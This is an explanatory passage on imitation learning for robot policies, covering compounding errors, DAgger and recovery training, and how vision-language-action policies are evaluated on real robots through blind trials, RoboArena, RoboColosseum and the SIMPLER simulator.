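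More recent VLAs still have this problem. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that models carried out a scene's familiar task even when the instruction was blank or asked for something else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) used LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of LIBERO, and found that three models went to the location of the scene's original task when asked for a different object. Other models responded to the instruction but reached for where the requested object had been during training, even if it was somewhere else.

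### Are the data wrong, or has the model learned badly?

A useful test for telling specification failures from learning failures is to imagine a policy that copies the operators perfectly, taking each action as often as they did for the same observation and instruction. The failure is one of specification if this policy would also do the wrong thing, and one of learning if only the trained policy would.

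Slow movements and detours are specification failures, because a perfect copy of the operators' behavior would reproduce them. A better model could make them worse by copying them more faithfully. The choice of arm for the hidden block is also a specification failure, although the operators made no mistakes. A perfect copy would still have to guess, because the recorded images leave out what the operators knew.

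A policy that brakes only when the brake light is already on has failed to learn what the driver did, which was to start braking when a pedestrian stepped out, while the light was still off. The data contain the right behaviour, but in so few frames that the loss barely penalises a policy for missing it.

Dataset shortcuts are harder to classify. If a viewpoint appears with only one task, the data contain no example of what to do when someone asks for another task from that viewpoint. A policy that follows the instruction and one that always does the usual task for that viewpoint fit the recordings equally well. People would assume that the instruction matters, but a model trained on these data may not learn this.

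Researchers have had success changing either the specification or the training. Xing and colleagues changed the specification by recording a third object. Lian and colleagues added a training term that favours actions from which the model can work out the instruction. On one set of simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent without new data.

### Can a policy do better than its demonstrators?

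A policy that copied its demonstrations perfectly could at best match them, but a trained policy can differ from its data in useful ways. The usual view, as Amin and colleagues stated it, is that any policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. The Maniformer team likewise writes that data quality sets the upper limit for imitation learning.

The clearest example of a model outperforming its demonstrators comes from chess. *Transcendence* (2024) trained a model on games by players up to a certain rating, and the model played better than any of them, but only at a low "temperature", which makes the model choose its most probable move nearly every time. This works like a majority vote. If different players make different mistakes, the most common move is often better than what any one player would have chosen.

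The same could happen with a robot. Suppose a task takes ten decisions, each operator gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. An operator succeeds in $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, of attempts. A policy that always takes the most common choice would succeed every time.

This kind of vote is harder in robotics because movements are continuous, and the average of two good routes around a vase can lead straight into it. π0 avoids this by sampling from the range of demonstrated behaviour, but sampling also reproduces mistakes about as often as people made them. In AgiBot's test, the policy kept most of the detours but smoothed out more than half of the extra jerkiness, perhaps because sudden movements varied from one demonstration to the next.

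The can-throwing experiment is only weak evidence that a robot policy did better than the demonstrations it was trained on. Half of the demonstrations were failures, and the policy with memory succeeded 70 per cent of the time. But Mandlekar and colleagues saved 40 versions during each training run, tested each on 50 attempts, and reported the best. If every version had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best of 40 would still score about 65 per cent by luck.

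Selecting demonstrations is a more direct way to outperform the typical demonstrator. If operators succeed in 60 per cent of episodes and the team keeps only the successes, a policy that imitates these well enough can succeed more often than the operators did. The team can also label recordings by quality, as Physical Intelligence did for π0.7.

Selecting the best operators doesn't always help, however. In the robomimic Square task, policies without memory succeeded 59 per cent of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the experienced operators, and 53 per cent when trained on all 300. Policies with memory did better with all 300, succeeding 78 per cent of the time compared with 66 per cent. The inexperienced operators' demonstrations apparently contained something useful that only the policies with memory could learn.

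Voting and selection also depend on differences between demonstrations. If a delayed video feed makes every operator pause before closing the gripper, neither method can remove the pause, because it is in every recording.

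## Why do small copying errors grow into failures?

A policy can learn from flawless demonstrations, copy nearly every action correctly, and still fail. Suppose it moves a cup towards a saucer and drifts 5 mm to one side. The camera now shows a view that appears in no demonstration, so the next action is more likely to be wrong. A wrong action can take the cup further off course, making the next view even less like the demonstrations.

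In ordinary supervised learning, a mistake on one image has no effect on the next, but a robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the situations it meets depend on its policy. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can therefore compound, and that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step the robot spends off course. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, in the situations the demonstrator reaches. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

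Until its first deviation, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a situation the demonstrator could have reached. The chance that the first deviation comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. The chance of at least one deviation is the sum of these chances over all $T$ steps, which is at most $T\varepsilon$.

After a deviation at step $t$, the policy can lose at most the $T-t+1$ steps that are left, counting the current one. This gives

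$$\text{expected extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

A longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and more steps that can go wrong afterward, which is why $T$ appears twice.

A policy that matches the demonstrator 99.9 per cent of the time has $\varepsilon=0.001$. In an episode of 500 steps, which lasts ten seconds at 50 actions a second, the chance of at least one deviation is at most $500\times0.001=0.5$. This is also an upper limit on the total variation distance between the policy's episodes and the demonstrator's. The bound on the extra cost is $500^2\times0.001=250$ steps, or half the episode.

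If a robot makes an error on 0.1 per cent of steps when tested on the demonstrations, it should make half a mistake on average in a 500-step episode. If the errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of at least one in an episode is 39 per cent. If the robot also never recovers from its first error, it loses an average of 107 steps per episode.

The bound describes the worst case, and most small deviations of a real arm do no harm. But some problems do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous prediction as input. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, his formula gives about 92 mistakes.

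### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell proposed training the policy on situations that it reaches itself. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced a year later. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy take control, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those situations.
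4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To see where $uT\varepsilon_N$ comes from, imagine that the policy controls the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step, and it takes $T$ such moves to give the policy the whole episode.

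If the expert needs five steps to undo any mistake, then $u=5$, and the main term in the example falls from 250 to 2.5. If the robot can make a mistake the expert can't undo, such as dropping a wine glass, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. Unlike the earlier error rate, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on all the situations visited during training, which may be harder to learn than those in the expert's own demonstrations.

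Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by a human driver didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart never fell off.

In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations included no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. The policies trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

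### Corrections from human operators

The driver in the racing game had to supply one steering value for each image, at five images a second. A two-armed robot needs many more values for each action, up to 50 times a second, and a person can't reliably supply them for a movement the policy is controlling.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), published in 2019, an operator watches the policy and takes control when it gets into trouble. The operator's actions during the takeover become new training data. Google's BC-Z project collected about half of its episodes in a similar way, and Physical Intelligence uses corrections in RECAP, its method for training π\*0.6.

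The theory behind DAgger requires an expert who gives the right action in every situation the policy visits, but a human operator gives none until they notice a problem and react. Small early errors, which would be the easiest to fix, may therefore go uncorrected. An operator who takes over late has to recover from an awkward position and may do it badly.

The equipment also makes takeovers harder, because the operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's gripper at that moment. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured hand movements from wherever the hand was when the operator pressed a button, so the operator didn't have to align it with the gripper first.

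### Does the length of the task have to matter?

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)$, which RT-2 also uses. The sum of this loss over an episode measures how probable the policy makes the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. The older analysis estimates the error per step and then multiplies it by $T$. Foster and colleagues directly bound the probability of a deviation anywhere in the episode, so they don't need that factor of $T$.

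For a finite set of $M$ candidate policies and $n$ demonstrations, they show that with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2M/\eta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $R$ is the largest possible return. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R$ is 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\eta=0.05$, the policy's success rate is then at most 8.5 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the limit grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$.

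The result depends on these conditions:

- The demonstrator's own policy is among the candidates.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural-network policies normally do. Otherwise the number of candidates grows with $T$.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If not, the guaranteed gap generally shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

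Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between the policy and its demonstrator. But the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the policy, which guaranteed the first condition. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex demonstrator, and the gap grew.

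### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even in some systems that look easy to control. In these systems, any disturbance dies out quickly, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Yet over $T$ steps, the error in use is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130.

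Their proof requires the following:

- The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't practise on it.
- The demonstrations cover only a narrow range of situations.
- The policy is smooth, so similar observations lead to similar actions.
- The policy picks one action at a time from the current observation alone, and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. Suppose the policy has drifted slightly to one side of the demonstrated path, and let $a$ be how strongly it reacts to that gap. With one choice of the paper's settings, each step multiplies the gap by $1.5+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.875$ in the second. The demonstrator uses $a=-1.5$ in the first and $a=0.875$ in the second, which would remove any gap in one step. But the demonstrations contain no gap, so they don't show which value to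 use.

The gap shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. That requires $a$ to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, about −0.31, multiplies the gap by 1.19 at each step, so a gap of 0.1 mm grows to 17 mm in 30 steps. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the demonstrator.

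The two papers are compatible. Foster and colleagues' result requires a policy that can match the demonstrator's action exactly. With continuous actions, a policy can be extremely close every time and never match. Splitting the actions into bins, as RT-2 does, makes exact matches possible, but it introduces rounding errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that these can compound too.

They also prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, the error can grow like $2^T$ whatever policy or training method the learner uses. But if the demonstrator's control is stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the error from plain behaviour cloning grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

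### Which result fits a robot arm?

A typical robot arm meets two of the conditions set by Foster and colleagues, because its policy uses the same parameters throughout and success or failure has a fixed range. It usually doesn't meet the other two, because operators vary and may respond to things the robot's cameras don't show, so a policy that sees only the recorded images can't fully reproduce what they do.

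The setting of Simchowitz and colleagues is closer to that of robot arms, which have continuous actions. The learner also doesn't know exactly how objects will respond to contact, and most demonstrations are clean successes. Still, the theorem shows only that errors grow exponentially in some systems. An arm moving through open air usually corrects small position errors by itself, but a cup resting on the rim of a saucer can tip over after a tiny push. The simulated walking figure also had continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow exponentially. Modern policies such as π0 also don't meet the theorem's last condition, because they predict many actions at once and their randomness depends on the situation.

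### Action chunks and broad training data

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several kinds of policy on a simulated version of their difficult system. With ordinary behaviour cloning, performance got worse during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every trained policy, because the system is stable when left alone. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better than ordinary cloning. Carrying out actions in chunks of four or eight helped further, and the error no longer grew exponentially.

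The team thinks chunks help because the policy can't react to its own errors in the middle of one, which gives the system's natural stability time to reduce them. This advantage disappears if the system is unstable. Chunks also reduce the number of decisions. With 50 actions per chunk, a 500-step episode needs only ten, although each is harder to get right. But the robot can't respond to a slipping object until the chunk ends. Hu and colleagues compromise by having the robot predict one second of movement, carry out the first half and then predict again. The simulation used a system designed to defeat cloning, so it doesn't measure how much chunks help a real arm.

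Broad training data can help by covering more of the situations a policy drifts into. Physical Intelligence gave this as a reason for the first stage of π0's training. Xiaomi's 49-point gain from first-stage training may come partly from this wider coverage, but it could also come from better recognition of new objects and rooms.

Even a large dataset may contain few recoveries from mistakes. Hu and colleagues examined a 1 per cent sample of DROID and found that only 3.68 per cent of episodes included a return to an earlier, familiar situation after something went wrong.

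### Teaching the robot to retry

RaC, from Carnegie Mellon University, adds such recoveries on purpose. A policy is first trained on complete demonstrations. An operator then watches the policy run and takes over when failure looks likely, moving the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current part of the task. The episode ends there, because anything after it would start from a situation the policy had not reached by itself.

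Training uses the operator's actions and any episodes the policy completed without help. It leaves out the policy's actions before a takeover, so the next policy doesn't copy the mistakes along with the recoveries.

Going backwards seems wasteful, but it is often easier to learn than a rescue. To hang up a shirt, the robot has to get the hanger into the collar precisely, whereas it can back away to any of many suitable positions and try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the robot recovers from 80 per cent of its failures. With unlimited retries, it succeeds in

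$$\frac{0.6}{1-0.4\times0.8}\approx 88\text{ per cent}$$

of episodes. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. Retrying would not have helped the policy that always slid the recycling bin, because it would have failed the same way every time.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real-world tasks using two robot arms: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. With five hours of data, their robot hung the shirt in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75 per cent with about 89 hours of demonstrations, and ByteDance's GR-3 reached about 64 per cent with 116 hours.

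Those projects used different robots and set-ups, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much data RaC saves. In the team's own laboratory, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting additional full demonstrations, but the team had the resources to make that real-robot comparison only for the shirt task. RaC also did better than HG-DAgger, whose operators mostly pushed the task forward and seldom backed up.

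The paper also reports that policies which recovered more often succeeded more often, and compares this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. The evidence for this is weaker because the policies with more recoveries came from later rounds of training, so they had also learned from more data of every kind. In simulation, RaC's successful episodes tended to take longer than those of the other methods.

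Even with recoveries, the robot failed to hang the shirt in 13 of 60 trials. The task has five parts, so a success rate of 78.3 per cent corresponds to about 95 per cent for each part. To hang 99 per cent of shirts, the robot would need to succeed at each part 99.8 per cent of the time, with less than a twentieth of its current failures. At its measured rate, and if each attempt is independent, its chance of hanging 20 shirts in a row is less than 1 per cent.

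## How are generalist policies tested on real robots when there is no reward function?

Most success rates in robot learning come from people watching a robot and counting its successes. Engineers can't rely on the training loss, because a policy can get worse at its task while its prediction error falls, as happened in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. They have to run each policy, and for every task someone has to decide which attempts count as successes.

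### Deciding what counts as success

People can disagree about whether a robot succeeded even when they watch the same attempt. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Three of the researchers watched, and two called the attempt a failure while one called it a success.

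They recommend writing a detailed criterion before the test. In this case, the robot would have to pick up the cup, pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it over. They also recommend that the task's designer write the criterion and someone else judge the attempts, which makes ambiguous wording easier to notice.

A yes-or-no criterion doesn't distinguish between failures, so many teams also use a rubric, a list of steps that the evaluator ticks off. One pancake-serving policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but succeeded in only 4, because it usually failed to pick the pancake up again. Teams can also use evaluators' judgements as rewards in later training.

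*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a card for each of its 20 tasks, giving the instruction, the starting scene, the success criterion, the steps that earn partial credit and a time limit of 20 to 150 seconds. In one task, a humanoid robot has to fold a towel in half, line up the edges and leave it flat on the table. The card lists five steps: walk forward, pick up the right side, fold the towel in half, pick up the left side, and fold it in half. The card is still ambiguous, because the instruction specifies one fold and the steps include two.

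No policy folded the towel. One of them, LingBot-VLA v2, still had an average progress score of 22.4 per cent. Its average and standard error imply that it completed one step in 22 of its 25 trials and two steps in the other three. Its success rate would therefore be:

- 100 per cent if one step were enough
- 12 per cent if the robot had to complete two steps
- 0 per cent if it had to fold the towel.

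Most of its partial credit probably came from walking up to the table.

A stricter success criterion can also change how two policies compare. On a laptop-closing task, π0.5 got the lid at least nearly closed in all 25 trials, and another policy, MolmoAct2, did so in 24. When the lid had to close completely, π0.5 succeeded in 17 trials and MolmoAct2 in seven, which widened the gap from 4 percentage points to 40.

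Partial credit can make a policy look much more capable than its success rate does. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* used a model to judge progress from video of RoboDojo's real-robot tasks. It reports that π0.5 got at least halfway through the task in 61 per cent of attempts and succeeded in 17 per cent.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose one policy succeeds in 35 of 50 trials and another in 40 of 50. The success rates are 70 and 80 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference is

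$$0.10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx0.10\pm0.17$$

The second policy could be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse than the first to 27 points better. With only ten trials per policy, as in the π0 tests, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±38 points.

If the true rates are 70 and 80 per cent, the number of trials each policy needs is approximately

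$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.8\times0.2)}{0.10^2}\approx290$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. With only 50 trials of each policy, the chance of detecting it falls to about 21 per cent. If each trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene, 580 trials take over 19 hours. Smaller differences require far more trials, and a team needs about 1,090 of each policy to tell a 75 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one.

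Kress-Gazit and colleagues want papers to report the number of trials as well as percentages. In their pancake task, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent). Despite this gap, they estimate an 11 per cent chance that the second policy is actually better.

### Blind trials and matched scenes

More trials don't correct for testing one policy under easier conditions than the other. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, using the same five starting arrangements of the shirt. The policies succeeded 72 and 80 per cent of the time, a difference of two trials. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the difference came from the other two. If the team had tested one policy mostly on the easy arrangements and the other mostly on the hard ones, it could have mistaken the effect of the arrangements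 for a large difference between the policies.

Test conditions can also change without anyone noticing. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the team retested the first policy on four of the arrangements. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from these, but now it failed all eight. If its true success rate were still 65 per cent and the attempts were independent, only about one in 4,400 such sets of eight attempts would all fail.

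Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies being compared within one session, so that a change in the light or a loose camera affects them all. The evaluator shouldn't know which policy is running, since people may be more generous to the one they built. The evaluator also shouldn't be the person who recorded the demonstrations, because that person knows how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well.

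### Toyota's test of large behaviour models

Toyota Research Institute followed these recommendations in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). "Large behaviour model" is Toyota's term for a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team tested whether this broad training works better than training a policy from scratch on one task. It trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, and then fine-tuned them on individual tasks.

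The main comparisons used 1,800 real-robot trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The team grouped the trials into bundles:

1. The evaluator arranges the objects to match a reference picture, which a program overlays on the live camera image.
2. Each policy attempts the task once from that scene, in random order. The evaluator doesn't know which policy is running and resets the scene after each attempt.
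3. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
4. The next bundle starts from a different scene.

Evaluators' judgements vary slightly even when they answer written questions. When other staff checked about 27 per cent of the recorded attempts, they disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3 per cent of cases and with the answers to the rubric questions in 6.3 per cent.

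Policies trained broadly and then fine-tuned did better overall than policies trained on a single task. On three familiar tasks under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on two and statistically indistinguishable on the third. Their advantage was easier to see when conditions changed. In simulation, where the team could run 200 trials per policy, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered ones.

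The team also designed five long real-robot tasks that were not in the broad training data, such as coring an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. With success rate as the measure, 50 trials were enough to show a clear advantage for the broadly trained model over the single-task policy on only two tasks. The advantage was clear on four when the measure was the share of steps completed. The single-task policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, and a broadly trained model fine-tuned on only 15 per cent of the demonstrations got significantly further through that task than the single-task policy trained on all of them.

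Without fine-tuning, the broadly trained model was never clearly better than the single-task policies on a real robot, and it was worse in three of eight comparisons. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have contributed to these results.

Some of the results depended on the time limit. Surprisingly, the policies succeeded more often at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot than in simulation. Simulated trials stopped at a fixed time, while a person decided when to end the real ones. When the team cut the real trials off at the simulation's time limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

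The team chose tasks hard enough to give success rates of around 50 per cent, because policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail are hard to compare. The rates are therefore useful for comparing policies but are a poor guide to how reliable a robot would be in a home. The statistics also cover only the uncertainty from testing, and training the same model again with different random choices might have given a better or worse policy.

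### RoboArena

Toyota's method works for a limited set of tasks in one organisation's laboratories. But a generalist policy is supposed to handle many tasks in many places, and it is very hard for different laboratories to recreate the same scene. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) therefore lets each evaluator choose the task and the scene, and requires only that the two policies being compared face the same conditions. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from language models, took the same approach earlier.

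An evaluator requests a comparison from a central server, which picks two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator sets up a scene, types an instruction and runs one policy, then restores the scene and runs the other. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one by their own criteria and explains the choice in writing.

The team tested seven policies at seven universities, all with the robot arm and cameras used for the DROID dataset. The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To turn preferences into a ranking, a standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

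$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A program finds the abilities that make the recorded preferences most probable. If A beats B in 75 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 75 per cent, the model predicts that A will beat C in 90 per cent. The ranking can therefore order policies that evaluators rarely or never compared directly.

The basic model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which isn't true when evaluators choose their own tasks. If a task is too easy or too hard for both policies, the preference says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each task belongs to one of several hidden categories:

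$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr)$$

$\nu_t$ is how common category $t$ is, $\tau_t$ is its difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is how much better or worse policy A does in that category than it usually does. Each term is the probability that A solves the task and B doesn't. The program estimates all of these numbers from the preferences alone. With seven policies and the default of 60 categories, there are 420 values of $\psi$ to estimate from 612 comparisons, so the team adds a penalty that keeps these values small.

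To check the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts. The team ranked the policies by average progress score across all attempts and treated that order as correct. RoboArena's rankings agreed with it better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. The version with task categories agreed best, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

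This is good evidence that a few comparisons can replace testing every policy on every task. It is weaker evidence that RoboArena is better than conventional testing, because the reference ranking used the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as the comparisons and included the same attempts. The conventional test was at a disadvantage because it used different tasks.

The best policy was a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens, though it moved even when an evaluator told it to do nothing. A policy with simple action bins, like those in RT-2, did badly on nearly every kind of task and often didn't move at all. The policies were generally better at moving objects than at folding cloth or using tools.

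In 11 per cent of comparisons, the preference didn't match the progress scores. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try. In another, both put a cup on the table, and one then kept grabbing it again. These preferences capture differences that a rubric would include only if its writer had thought of them.

### RoboColosseum

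RoboArena used only one type of robot, and its free choice of tasks makes it hard to test the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle. Its creators listed both limitations. Nguyen and colleagues point them out too, and add that a network run by students and volunteers is difficult to keep going. RoboColosseum, from the National University of Singapore and several partners, has up to 30 full-time operators. It uses four types of robot in homes, offices, factories and other everyday places.

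The benchmark has two parts. In the Fine-tune Track, five VLAs each learn a task from the same 100 demonstrations and attempt it 25 times. There are five tasks for each robot. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 82 | 78 | 59 | 40 | 37 |
| Franka, the arm used in DROID | 42 | 84 | 54 | 16 | 41 |
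| YAM, two arms | 20 | 94 | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| G1, a humanoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policies' ranking depends heavily on the robot and its tasks. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in the holder in 88 per cent of trials. The high scores come from favourable conditions, since the team recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot.

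The Open Track resembles RoboArena. Operators choose tasks, and the policies get no extra training on them. The evaluations ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026 and produced 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. The evaluations included three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which controlled the robots through a software interface and had not seen any of the demonstrations.

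Although operators record their preferences, the main Open Track ranking uses whether each policy succeeded. It assumes that policy $p$ succeeds on task $t$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_p-\beta_t)$, where $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty. Operators rate the difficulty from 1 to 10, which gives the program a starting estimate. The program lowers this estimate if both policies succeed and raises it if both fail. Preferences alone would not distinguish these two cases.

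The systems rarely succeeded, completing 30.7 per cent of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4 per cent at tasks rated 9 or 10. Across 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made more progress on average than the VLAs they faced, and Grok 4.7 made less.

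Good results in one track did not predict good results in the other. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning. Differences in the tasks, the starting versions of the models and how they were ranked may explain some of this. Still, a buyer who plans to fine-tune a model on their own task shouldn't rely on an open-ended ranking to choose one.

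The team also tested how much the Open Track ranking depends on where the comparisons take place, by repeatedly splitting the sites into two random halves and ranking the systems separately on each. The two rankings put about 85 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order for the Franka and YAM robots, but 59 per cent for the SO-101, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

It took about 1,120 randomly chosen comparisons to reproduce 90 per cent of the pairwise order in the full ranking, and about 4,750 to reproduce 95 per cent. Choosing the most uncertain pairs to compare next cut the number needed for 90 per cent to between 400 and 500. These figures measure agreement with the benchmark's own final ranking, so they can't show whether that ranking is right.

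### What a preference ranking leaves out

Bradley-Terry abilities are only relative. Adding 5 to every policy's $\theta$ changes none of the predictions, so a policy can rank first even if it nearly always fails. In a separate analysis of RoboColosseum's Open Track that compared progress, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimate of the five VLAs in all six kinds of task, with scores of 58 to 77 per cent against an average opponent, but its success rates were between 6 and 13 per cent.

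Rankings also give little information about rare accidents. If a policy has no accidents in $n$ independent trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. Each RoboArena policy made 612 attempts, counting those for the reference ranking. Even if one of them had no accidents, its true rate could be 0.5 per cent, or one accident every ten days for a robot that does 20 tasks a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an accident.

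Scores may not show when a policy has behaved dangerously. In RoboArena, a policy can lose a comparison for breaking a glass just as it can for being slow. A specially trained evaluator also tests each new policy first and keeps unsafe ones out of the pool, which protects the robots but removes the worst behaviour from the data. In RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, operators stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on one YAM task after one trial and GR00T N1.7 on another after nine, both for safety reasons. Each policy scores 0 per cent on the task where it was stopped, the same as a policy that harmlessly misses the object 25 times.

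The ranking also doesn't record why evaluators preferred a policy. One evaluator may value speed and another gentle handling, and the fitted ability combines both preferences. RoboArena collects written reasons, and a language model summarises them in a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, with links to the videos. But the reasons don't affect the ranking, so someone who needs a robot to handle glassware has to read the reports or run their own tests.

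## Can simulators, video models or AI judges replace real-robot tests?

It takes almost 600 real trials to distinguish a policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent, so teams look for tests that take less work. They can run the policy in a physics simulator, or in a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show. They can also run the real robot and have an AI judge score the recordings instead of a person. These substitutes are only useful if they predict what people would find in real trials.

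### SIMPLER

Most simulated benchmarks train and test policies in the same simulator. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) instead takes policies trained on real robots and tests them in SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of the RT-1 and Bridge scenes.

The team replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm's path matched the real one's. Before this, the simulated arm missed a Coke can when given commands that had worked on the real robot. The team also put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and recoloured the objects and the arm to make the images look right.

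Small differences in appearance greatly affected success rates in simulation. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time with one of the corrected versions. On drawer tasks, matching the drawer and arm but not the background widened the average gap between real and simulated success from 27 to 33 percentage points, while matching all three narrowed it to 14.

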